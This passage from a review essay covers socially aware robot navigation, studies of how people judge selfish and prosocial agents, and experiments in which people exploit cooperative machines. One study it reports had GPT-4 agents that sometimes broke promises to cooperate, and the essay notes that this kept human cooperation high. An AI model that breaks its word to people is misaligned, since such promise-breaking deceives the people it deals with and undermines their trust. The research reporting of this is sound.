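| Fixed distance, sees only the present | 2 | 2 | 197 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
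| Fixed distance, sees the last 3 seconds | 2 | 0 | 632 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Individual distances, sees the last 3 seconds | 0 | 0 | 34 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

The drop in intrusions is large, but the fixed-distance robots had little chance of avoiding them. They had learned to keep 0.2 metres away, and because the radii were spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 metres, about three quarters of the people wanted more space than that. A robot with a fixed distance of 0.8 metres would have been a fairer comparison. It might have intruded just as rarely but taken longer detours, in which case the benefit of treating people individually would have been time saved.

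The fixed-distance robot intruded over three times as often when it could see more of people's movements. Perhaps it learned that people who guard their space will step back, so it kept driving. People reached their destinations no sooner with any one of the three robots than with the others, so the considerate robot benefited them by giving them more room.

Tretter, Flögel and colleagues (2025), in *SINRL*, kept the formula but ran the robot's policy on a *spiking* neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. They estimate that the policy would use about a fiftieth as much energy on a chip built for such networks as on an ordinary graphics processor. They compared it in simulation with the 2024 design and SARL, an older program with a fixed distance. Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal, the share in which it hit a person,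 and the number of intrusions in 200 runs.

| Robot | Circle, similar starts | Circle, varied starts | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL, fixed distance | 93.0%, 0.0%, 93 | 98.4%, 0.1%, 203 | 96.4%, 0.2%, 72 |
| 2024 design | 99.8%, 0.2%, 7 | 86.1%, 7.1%, 52 | 80.4%, 2.4%, 66 |
| Spiking version | 99.7%, 0.4%, 8 | 99.3%, 0.8%, 27 | 88.6%, 4.5%, 40 |

The individual approach again led to fewer intrusions, but SARL hit fewer people in all three layouts. With random starts and goals, the spiking robot hit someone in 4.5% of runs and SARL in 0.2%. The reward settings may partly explain this, because the penalty for a collision is smaller than the total penalty for four steps in a lone person's space. The 2024 design, which had no collisions in its original tests, had collisions in 7% of runs once the starting positions varied more.

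### Right of way at a crosswalk

When two paths cross, a robot needs more than distance to decide who should go first. In one experiment from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot and a simulated pedestrian meet at a crosswalk. Each is rewarded for reaching its own side quickly, and both lose points if they collide. The robot doesn't know the pedestrian's reward, so it starts with a guess and revises it over repeated crossings to give the pedestrian's actual moves a higher probability. An outer loop then adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the robot's reward, and the process repeats.

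Collisions increased at first, as the robot and the pedestrian learned to head straight for their goals, and then declined. After about 100 rounds, both usually arrived safely. The robot's total reward was −21.1 and the pedestrian's was −13.2, close to the −20.2 and −13.0 achieved by a method that was given both rewards from the start. A method based on the assumption that the two shared a single reward, as in an assistance game, produced totals of −54.2 and −38.1.

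Mao and colleagues conclude from the low collision rate that the robot learned to respect the pedestrian's right of way. But the rate would be just as low if the pedestrian, rather than the robot, always yielded. The only shared penalty they describe is for collisions, so the pedestrian also has a reason to avoid them. To test the claim, they would have to count how often the pedestrian slowed down or swerved.

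This robot also gives no weight to the pedestrian's welfare. It uses the pedestrian's inferred reward to predict what they will do, then maximises its own reward. If it yields, it does so to avoid the collision penalty, and a delay that affects only the pedestrian does not reduce its reward.

### What pedestrians felt

The most extensive trial with a real robot did not include learned policies. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) sent a small wheeled robot through 320 encounters with 30 volunteers, who rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight from 1 to 5. The researchers had wanted to include reinforcement learning, but most policies trained with social penalties performed poorly in the real world and usually failed to reach the goal. SARL could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer. Speed, at least, is no longer an obstacle, since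 JESSI needs about 20 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary laptop processor.

Trepella and colleagues instead tested eight versions of conventional programs. Some used the *social force model*, which treats people as if they pushed the robot away. Four of the results show why distance is an unreliable stand-in for comfort:

| Scene and program | Average closest approach | Reached goal | Safety rating | Overall rating |
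|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed crowd, DWA | 0.25 m | 5 of 5 | 2.67 | 2.30 |
| Mixed crowd, DWA with social forces | 0.53 m | 5 of 5 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Narrow turn, MPPI | 0.50 m | 3 of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Narrow turn, DWA with social forces | 0.83 m | 1 of 5 | 3.62 | 2.38 |

In the mixed crowd, people preferred the robot that kept further away. The plain DWA robot got a poor safety rating at an average distance of 0.25 metres, even though JESSI's rule would impose no penalty at that distance. At the narrow turn, one robot kept the greatest distance by stopping in the corner just as somebody was trying to come out, and it got the lowest overall rating of the eight. Each combination had five runs, so most differences in the ratings could be due to chance. Only the low naturalness rating for this hesitant robot remained significant after statistical correction.

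How the robot moves seems to matter as well as where it goes. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compared two force-based programs on a real robot. One responds to distance, and the other to the time left before a collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A robot two metres away and closing at two metres per second is one second from a collision, while a robot rolling alongside at the same distance is not getting closer. Pedestrians found the time-based version more comfortable, though it drove more slowly. They were more comfortable still when a person steered the robot by remote control, and their ratings suggest this was because it moved more smoothly.

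Some evidence supports treating people individually. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot that they believed was driving itself, although a hidden operator controlled it. Their comfort didn't increase over five successive encounters, and the differences between volunteers persisted. *ACME* (2026), which measured how closely pedestrians pass one another in several countries, found that they accept less room at their sides in corridors than in open spaces. A robot that learns a personal radius for each pedestrian would therefore also have to adjust it to the width of the corridor.

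People have rated one reinforcement learning design, though only in virtual reality. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, trained an agent with a fixed weight σ on the discomfort it causes. They calculated discomfort with a formula fitted to earlier experiments on how people walk around one another, which makes it greater in front of a person than behind. The agent crossed in front of the person in 5 of 42 test scenes, compared with 23 without this difference between front and back. Thirty students and staff wearing headsets stood still while the agent walked past. They rated it 4.21 out of 5 on average, 1.12 points higher than the better of two older rule-based programs.

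Participants rated the agent only at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0 it took the shortest path, and at σ = 2 the researchers judged its detours excessive, based on the paths rather than on anyone's comfort. Participants never compared the considerate agent with the same agent at σ = 0, so the ratings don't show how much of its advantage came from the weight. Inspecting paths is a poor substitute for ratings, because people in *Point of View* (2026) judged identical robot paths differently from overhead than from a pedestrian's position.

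*Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) compared a program that learned from experts how to adjust a robot's navigation settings with one based on reinforcement learning. In a blind test with ten groups of participants, pedestrians rated the expert-trained program higher for both safety and social acceptance.

Most of the people in these trials were young, and many were already familiar with robots. The volunteers in *RESONATE* were all between 20 and 40. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) recruited ten men, with an average age of 23, through a mechanical engineering department. Someone with a walking frame may want much more room than these volunteers did, and is less able to show it by stepping aside.

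## How people judge selfish and prosocial agents: the Coins experiments

The pedestrians in the robot trials rated machines they encountered only briefly. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) wanted to know which agents people would choose to deal with again. They had 501 people play a two-player game for money with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some agents gave the other player's points as much weight as their own, and others gave them none.

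The researchers measured people's impressions with two ratings that psychologists use to study how people judge one another. *Warmth* is how well-meaning someone seems, and *competence* is how capable they seem of doing what they intend.

### The game

In Coins, two players of different colours walk around a room of 11 by 11 cells. About 18 coins, each in one of the players' colours, appear at random during a one-minute game, and a player collects a coin by stepping on it. Each coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

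A player therefore gains by taking every coin within reach. If both players do this, about half the coins each takes are the other's colour. On average, each coin then earns its collector 1 point and lowers the other player's score by 1, so the two scores add up to roughly zero. If both collect only their own colour, neither loses any points.

### The four agents

The agents learned by playing against copies of themselves for 50 million steps. Their reward used a social value orientation of either 0° (selfish) or 45° (prosocial). For an agent with angle θ, taking a coin in the other player's colour is worth

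cos θ × 1 + sin θ × (−2)

which is 1 at 0° and −0.71 at 45°. It reaches zero at about 27°, so an agent doesn't need to weigh both players equally to learn to leave the other's coins alone. As expected, the selfish agents took coins of both colours, and their combined score stayed near zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the wrong colour, and their combined score rose.

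The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones. There are only five possible actions, so a random one is sometimes what the agent would have chosen anyway, and a clumsy agent does what it intended about 60% of the time. Clumsiness makes a selfish agent take fewer of the other player's coins, because it takes fewer coins altogether, but it makes a prosocial agent take more of them, because it sometimes lands on a coin it was trying to avoid.

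### Three ways of asking

In the first study, 101 people each played 12 games, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. After every game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was. After every second game they also said which of their last two partners they preferred.

The second study repeated this with 99 new people. To control for loss aversion, the researchers added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. The collector now earned 3 points for a coin of either colour. The other player earned 2 points if the coin was in the collector's colour and nothing if it was in their own. Each point was worth 2 cents.

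The third study kept the new scoring but replaced the question about preference with a decision. Each of 301 people played one game with one agent and rated it. They learned about a second game only afterwards, and could choose to play it with the same agent or alone. McKee and colleagues call this *partner choice*. Because the choice affected their pay, people had less reason to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also compare it to deciding whether to adopt an AI system, as when a commuter tries a few rides in a self-driving car before giving up driving.

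That comparison works for the passenger but not for the driver in the next lane, who can't decline to share the road with the car. The choice between playing with an agent and playing alone also may not show whether someone liked the agent. They might keep playing with one they disliked because playing alone was dull, or leave one they liked because they expected to collect more coins without it.

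### Warmth, competence and points

The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Warmth combines the ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned", and competence combines "competent" and "intelligent".

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Warmth of prosocial agents | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
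| Competence of clumsy agents | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Competence of skilled agents | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |

People could evidently tell a selfish agent from a prosocial one after one minute. They also noticed the difference in skill, but it affected their ratings much less than selfishness did, even though half of a clumsy agent's moves were random.

McKee and colleagues then compared how well three things predicted which agents people preferred: the agents they had played with, the points they had earned, and their ratings. R² measures how much of the variation in preferences a prediction accounts for. The third study uses a different version of R², so its R² values can be compared only with one another. AIC measures fit and penalises extra predictors, and lower values are better.

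| Prediction based on | Study 1, R² | Study 2, R² | Study 3, R² | Study 3, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents they played with | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 | 372.5 |
| Points earned | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 | 390.5 |
| Warmth and competence ratings | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 | 356.2 |

The ratings gave the best prediction every time, mostly because of warmth. In the third study, each additional point in the warmth rating multiplied the odds that a person kept playing with the agent by 2.1, enough to raise a 50% chance to 68%. Perceived competence made no detectable difference. When the researchers analyzed warmth, competence and game score together, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) multiplied the odds by 2.27 for warmth and 1.47 for score.

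Points mattered, but less than warmth. However, this comparison is more biased against points than it looks, partly because people didn't know their scores. During a game, the screen showed only the last three coins collected by anyone, with no running total. A warmth rating may partly reflect a player's own rough count of how many coins the agent had taken from them, and that count could easily guide their choice better than an exact score they never saw.

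The second is the new scoring, which gives both players 2 extra points whenever either collects a coin. McKee and colleagues describe this as preserving the dilemma because every outcome rises by the same amount, but the total added to a game depends on how many coins the players collect. If four more coins than usual appear and the players collect them all, the new rule alone adds 8 points to each player's score, however the agent behaves. The score is therefore a weaker indicator of how the agent treated the person, which may partly explain why its R² fell from 0.363 to 0.214 between the first two studies.

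The new rules also change how a selfish agent affects its partner. In the first study, the agent takes away points the person already has. In the other two, the person loses only the chance to earn 3 points from the coin the agent took, and loses nothing if they would never have reached it. People still found the selfish agents cold, so their dislike doesn't depend on seeing their own score go down.

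### Why prefer the clumsy selfish agent?

In all three studies, people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one, although McKee and colleagues had expected them to prefer partners who were both warm and competent. In the first two studies, with warmth held equal, each additional point of rated competence lowered the odds of preferring an agent by about 20%.

The obvious explanation is that a skilled selfish agent takes more from its partner. In an invented example under the first study's rules, nine coins of each colour appear. A skilled selfish agent takes five of each and leaves eight for the person, who scores 8 − 10 = −2 points. A clumsy one takes only two of each, and the person collects 11 of the rest and scores 11 − 4 = 7. The first study found that each extra point multiplied the odds of preferring a partner by 1.12, so a difference of nine points would nearly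 triple them.

The order of preference that McKee and colleagues describe fits this explanation. It separates the two selfish agents by skill but not the two prosocial ones, and a skilled prosocial agent takes nothing from its partner. The competence ratings from the first two studies fit too. People rated the selfish agents as more competent than the prosocial ones, presumably because the selfish agents collected more coins, so a high rating was partly a sign that the agent had taken the person's coins.

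The researchers held people's scores constant to test whether they disliked competence itself or disliked feeling robbed. In the first two studies, perceived competence still counted slightly against an agent, with odds ratios of 0.85 and 0.80 per standard deviation. In the third, it had no detectable effect. A dislike of competence itself should have produced some effect there too, but the third study had only one game per person, so it was less able to detect a small one. Participants also never saw their total scores, so people with the same score may have felt robbed to different degrees.

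In the journal version of the paper, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) suggest other explanations. People may see an incompetent partner as especially warm to make up for its incompetence. The ratings give this some support, since people in the first two studies rated the clumsy agents as slightly warmer overall, though the effect differed between selfish and prosocial agents. The instructions may also have made the game seem like a contest, so that people took selfishness for skill. Or the result may come from the researchers' choice of settings, since they tested only two angles and two levels of clumsiness in these studies.

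People's written comments afterwards suggest that they objected to how the selfish agents used their skill. One player felt "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent and wanted to download its program and erase it, complaining that both could have benefited by collecting their own colours. In the second and third studies, people used slightly more positive language about agents they had rated as competent, which suggests that they didn't dislike competence itself. Some who had played with prosocial agents felt guilty about taking the agents' coins.

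To settle the question, researchers could pay everyone the same regardless of score, or give the agent a skill it could use without taking anything from the person. Later studies tried versions of both, but in settings other than Coins.

### A partner that takes your target

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play an online game in which a person and a program intercepted moving targets for a team score. Each target was worth up to 15 points and disappeared when either player reached it. The programs followed rules written by the researchers and didn't learn.

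The "Ignorant" program planned the best route for itself without considering where the person was going. The other four avoided any target the person had clicked on. One did only that, while the others also kept to the opposite side of the field, delayed their moves or went for low-value targets. Each participant tried two of the five programs and chose one. When there were at most five targets on the screen, people chose Ignorant in 20% of the comparisons that included it. With up to 15 targets, they chose it in 23%.

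Consideration lowered the team's score very little. With few targets, teams with the Ignorant program scored highest, closely followed by teams with the program that only avoided the person's targets. With many targets, teams with the considerate program were slightly ahead, though the difference could be chance.

In this game, people's own points did not predict which program they chose. They preferred programs whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the program more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided programs that "stole" targets they were already chasing. Their ratings of the program's competence had no clear effect on their choice.

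This suggests that people object to having something snatched from them even when the total makes no difference to them. But everyone received the same $5 for taking part, so nobody had a financial reason to care about their own score, whereas points in Coins were worth money. The Ignorant program also differed from the selfish 0° agents, because all its points went to the team and it was inconsiderate only in getting in the person's way.

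### When skill takes nothing away

*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) separated skill from harm by telling people about a partner instead of letting them watch it play. In the study, 400 Americans played one round of a *trust game*. The participant has 10 tokens and sends any number of them to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to give back. A short description told participants whether the partner was a human or an AI agent, whether it wanted what was best for them or for itself, and whether its skill at the game was 1 or 10 out of 10.

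| Partner | Wants what's best for you | Wants what's best for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 tokens sent | 4.85 tokens sent |
| AI agent | 6.32 tokens sent | 3.47 tokens sent |

Warmth mattered more than competence when the partner was an AI agent, contrary to what the researchers had expected, and a self-interested AI agent received less than a self-interested human. Participants sent slightly more to skilled partners (5.56 tokens) than to unskilled ones (4.89), and there was no sign that competence helped selfish partners less than well-meaning ones. In Coins, by contrast, people shied away from skilled selfish partners. The results may differ because a partner in this game can't take more than the participant sends, however skilled it is. But it is also unclear what skill means when the partner only decides how much to return, and each token was worth just a penny.

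The lower trust in self-interested AI may reflect a broader difference in how people see machines and other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which pools results from many experiments, found that people rate artificial agents as less likeable and less competent than human partners. The differences were small to medium.

People clearly preferred groups of robots they rated as competent when the robots had only a shared goal. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, showed 90 people videos online of ten simulated robots searching for a hidden area that all of them had to reach. Ratings of competence and warmth both strongly predicted which groups people would want as teammates, with standardised weights of 0.92 and 0.74 respectively. The time the group actually took had a weight of only 0.12.

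The robots in the swarm study had no faces and didn't speak, but their behavior still affected how warm people thought they were. A robot that found the area could keep exploring for up to 16 seconds, passing the location on to any robots it met, before it went there itself. The longer the robots did this, the warmer people rated the group, with the full 16 seconds adding about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The robots' speed had no effect on either rating.

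In a second experiment, 16 people came to a laboratory and steered one of the robots. They distinguished the groups in much the same way as the observers had, but gave lower ratings to the groups that the observers had rated high on both warmth and competence, and higher ratings to those rated low on both. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute this to the participants being part of the team. However, they had selected the groups by the observers' ratings, and extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when measured again.

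### With a robot at the table

The players in the Coins studies were American volunteers from a recruitment website, with an average age of 33. They watched coloured squares on a screen for a minute at a time. A machine in the same room, or one they lived with for months, might make a different impression. There is some evidence that the warmth and competence ratings also apply to physical robots. In *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020) had people interact with a robot that behaved in different ways, and found that warmth and competence best predicted whether they wanted to interact with it again.

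The closest counterpart with physical robots came in 2019, three years before the Coins experiments. *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, by Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, describes a game played by 70 people at the offices of a large energy company. Each person formed a band with two robot heads. In most rounds, each player improved either their instrument, which made the band's next album more likely to succeed, or their marketing, which raised only their own income from a successful album. One robot always chose the instrument and the other always chose marketing. If three albums failed, everyone lost all their money. The researchers had secretly fixed the dice so that the rounds were identical for all participants until the last, when half won and half lost.

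| | Prosocial robot | Selfish robot |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 3.51 |
| Discomfort (1 to 7) | 1.90 | 2.90 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 3.91 |
| Chosen as future partner after losing | 34 | 1 |
| Chosen as future partner after winning | 21 | 14 |

People who had lost rated the selfish robot as clearly less competent than the prosocial one, and people who had won saw no significant difference. Correia and colleagues had expected people to find the selfish robot more competent because it made more money. But when a band succeeds or fails as a group, a member who neglects their instrument apparently doesn't look skilled. In Coins, where the players had separate scores, people tended to see the selfish agents as more competent.

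Because the dice were fixed, this is the best evidence on whether people care about a partner's selfishness or about the money they lose through it. The robots made the same choices in both groups, and people rated the prosocial one warmer by about the same amount whether the band won or lost. Yet after a loss all but one person chose the prosocial robot as a future partner, while the 21 to 14 split after a win could easily be chance. People noticed the selfishness either way, but it clearly decided their choice only when they had lost their money and could blame the robot. A company that tested a selfish robot only on tasks that went well might conclude that its customers didn't mind the selfishness.

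## Whether people return or exploit a machine's consideration

People who would rather deal with a prosocial machine don't necessarily treat it well. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver says she goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. One driver like this delays a robotaxi by a few seconds, but if everybody drove like her, it might never cross the intersection. A robot that always gives way could therefore fail at its own task even if nobody wishes it harm. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy warns that if nobody lets self-driving cars join the traffic, they will create traffic jams of their own.

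### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers meet where only one can go first, and each either gives way or pushes ahead. The payoffs below are from an experiment in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). The person's points are listed first and the machine's second.

| | Machine gives way | Machine pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives way | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
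| Person pushes ahead | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the machine gives way with probability p, the person gets an average of 20 + 50p points by giving way and 100p by pushing ahead, so a selfish person pushes ahead whenever p is above 0.4. If the machine always gives way, a selfish person gets 100 points every time and the machine gets 20.

Making the machine more selfish doesn't solve this. Once the person is sure to push ahead, the machine gets 20 points by giving way and nothing by pushing ahead, so even a fully selfish machine gives way. The machine loses because the person knows in advance what it will do. To deter a selfish person, it would have to push ahead at least 60% of the time, and it would then crash into many of those who pushed ahead anyway. With a more realistic penalty for crashing, such as 1,000 points taken from the person, pushing ahead about 3% of the time would be enough. But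 a car that deliberately risked a crash in 3% of such encounters would be unacceptable.

Not everybody would exploit the machine, though. If a person values each of the machine's points at w of their own, giving way is worth 70 + 70w to them and pushing ahead is worth 100 + 20w. They give way when w is above 0.6, which corresponds to a social value orientation of about 31°. Many people are that considerate towards other people, but they may not treat machines the same way.

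### What people expected and what they did

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 people recruited through an American online labour market. Each person played one game once, for up to about $2, against either another person or an AI agent. The agent was a simple program that cooperated as often as people had in the same game. In the main experiments, the researchers told participants that it was being developed to respond to outcomes much as humans do.

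Apart from chicken, they used four games:

- **Trust.** The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both players choose at once. They get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing.
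- **Stag hunt.** Both get 100 if both cooperate. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.
- **Reciprocity.** The partner takes a risk that can't earn it anything extra. The participant then either splits the winnings equally or keeps everything.

| Game | Expected cooperation from a human | Expected cooperation from AI | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
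|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | – | – | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated less with AI agents than with other people, but they expected about as much cooperation from both, so distrust can't explain the difference. They took advantage of the machine mainly when they gained by it. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but loses 50 points by defecting, and the difference in cooperation with human and AI partners in that game could be chance. A wish to beat the machine therefore doesn't explain the lower cooperation well either. In the reciprocity game, people who exploited the AI also felt much less guilty than those who exploited a person.

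The evidence that people exploit AI is strongest in the trust game, where the second player already knew that the machine had cooperated. It is weaker in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Karpus and colleagues tested only whether people cooperated less with AI, and a test for a difference in either direction would have narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold in both games. When they repeated the trust game and chicken with new descriptions of the AI agent, people still exploited it in the trust game, but more people cooperated in chicken than before. The researchers attribute the increase partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

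None of these agents was known to give way every time. The trust and reciprocity games come closest, because the machine had already cooperated when the person chose. In both games, people cooperated with the machine about half as often as with a person.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared their play with that of the 604 Americans who played the same games in the earlier study.

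| Share who cooperated | US, with a human | US, with AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Expectations of human and AI partners were again similar. Across both games, 61% of the Japanese participants expected a human partner to cooperate and 57% expected an AI agent to.

In the trust game, the gap between how people treated human and AI partners was clearly smaller in Japan, but in the prisoner's dilemma the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation as absent in Japan, but their study was too small to establish that. By their calculation, it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed there. Their results are better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than that it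 doesn't exist.

Japanese participants who exploited the machine also felt guiltier about it than Americans who did, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5), while Japanese participants felt about the same whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers suggest that guilt may restrain people in Japan, but note that they found only a correlation. The ratings also come only from people who exploited their partner, so they leave out anyone whom guilt stopped.

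It is unclear why people in Japan would feel this way. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier findings that Japanese people are more likely than Americans to believe robots can have emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation or think more about a human who might benefit from the machine's success. They expect driverless taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York if people behave on the road as they do in these games.

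### How general is the pattern?

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* pools experiments in which the machine performed as well as the human partner it replaced. Across ten results from nine studies, people behaved less prosocially towards machines than towards humans, with a Hedges' g of −0.648 (95% confidence interval −0.82 to −0.48). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the behaviour is normally distributed, this means about 74% of people with a human partner were more prosocial than the average person with a machine.

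The same meta-analysis found hardly any difference in *strategic economic behaviour*, meaning choices in games where each player must anticipate the other's moves (g = −0.086, which could be chance). The prosocial measures included dictator games, where one player alone decides how to share some money. People may therefore treat a machine worst when it can't respond. The American results fit this, since the gap was largest in the trust game, where the second player moved last. But the pooled studies differed in many other ways.

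*The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which concluded that people act more selfishly towards computer players and try to exploit them. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to avoid a shared risk. Groups with three AI agents succeeded no more often than all-human groups, although the agents came from groups that had succeeded before. The people in the mixed groups earned more on average, which is consistent with their leaving more of the contributions to the machines.

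People can't single out a machine if they see only the group's combined behaviour. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a program played ten rounds of a game in which each could contribute to a common fund. The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average, and the researchers labelled it either a human or an AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not.

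In a game run by Correia and colleagues, people played in a band with a selfish robot and a prosocial robot that always put the band first. Each person decided four times whether to help the band or raise their own income, and they chose their own income 40% of the time. Only eight of the 70 people put the band first every time. When the band lost, people blamed the selfish robot's strategy (5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7) more than their own (3.3). Because every band included both robots, it is impossible to tell whether people were taking advantage of the prosocial robot or responding to the selfish one.

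### Making consideration conditional

A machine could be considerate only towards people who are considerate in return. The best-known rule of this kind is *tit for tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. With the chicken payoffs above, a person who always gives way to a tit-for-tat machine gets 70 points per encounter. Someone who alternates between pushing ahead and giving way averages 60, and someone who always pushes ahead gets 100 the first time and nothing after that. Over many encounters, even a selfish person does better by giving way.

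Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this rule in two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that the researchers called either a bot or a human. The partner was always a program, and it played tit for tat, always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. In both experiments, people cooperated less with supposed bots than with supposed humans. When the partner always cooperated, this gap widened over the ten rounds, as it would if people gradually learned that they could exploit the bot.

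Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation both kept cooperation high. Compared with a random partner, a tit-for-tat partner raised the odds that people cooperated by a factor of 2.5 in the first experiment and 4.0 in the second. A partner that always cooperated raised them by factors of 2.3 and 2.6, and the margins of error overlap. In the second experiment, people cooperated less with a tit-for-tat bot than with a supposed human who played the same way. Making a machine's consideration conditional therefore seems to limit exploitation over time, but it doesn't make people treat the machine like a person.

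Other experiments suggest that people respond to a robot's conduct. In *Human-robot cooperation in economic games*, participants copied the robot's previous moves even though the robot chose them at random, and they were generous only when their own scores were high. *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (2019) varied how selfish its robots were and concluded that cooperation with robots follows the same rule as cooperation between people.

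Tit for tat is hard to use on the road, where a car rarely meets the same driver twice and can't retaliate by crashing into people. But drivers may learn what to expect from a whole fleet. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation with 1,152 students, mostly from Chinese universities. In the main test, students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The machines ran on GPT-4, a large language model, and could exchange messages with the students before each choice. The researchers told each machine to be cooperative, selfish or "fair", which meant balancing its own interest against the common one while slightly favouring itself.

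Students cooperated with the fair machines about as often as with other students. These machines usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome. Students cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative machines, and less still with the selfish ones. Students who played with fair machines also believed that other participants cooperated with such machines, whereas those who played with cooperative machines were divided about whether others would cooperate in return or exploit the machines.

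This result is the strongest evidence that a machine can be so considerate that it does worse at its own goals. It doesn't show that broken promises cause people to cooperate, because the three kinds of machine also wrote different messages. A designer who doesn't want a robot to break promises could have it make fewer of them, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Keeping some weight on the machine's own task

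The fair machines were also supposed to favour themselves slightly, so the same result gives some support to keeping a weight on the machine's own task. Waymo's cars seem to have moved in this direction. Bindley (2025), in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car but have since begun to put their own progress first. This is a journalist's account and does not measure how often people took advantage of the cars before and after the change.

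In chicken, putting a weight β on the machine's own task helps only if it changes what people expect the machine to do. The weight can help more directly when the machine faces a long line of people. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting to cross a busy corridor. It loses 2 points for each person it lets pass, and if it goes first, one person loses 5 points. If the robot considers only the next person, it waits whenever 2β is less than 5(1 − β), or β is below about 0.71. If it expects 30 more people, going first saves it 60 points, so it goes whenever β is above about 0.08.

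A robot that looks only a moment ahead can have a good reason to give way to each person and still never cross. The courteous car, which planned one second at a time, could have this problem. Giving more weight to its own goals when it is in danger, as Pac-Man did, would help only if the robot counted the growing delay when estimating its own prospects.

### Accepting the loss

A designer may also decide that the robot should lose these contests because the person's interests matter more. In chicken, a person who pushes ahead of a yielding machine gains 30 points and the machine loses 50. If nobody benefits from the machine's points, the person gains and nobody loses. In most of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, nobody benefited from the AI agent's points, so people who exploited it may have reasonably concluded that they were harming no one. In one version, the agent earned money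 for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. But Karpus and colleagues also cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to another person.

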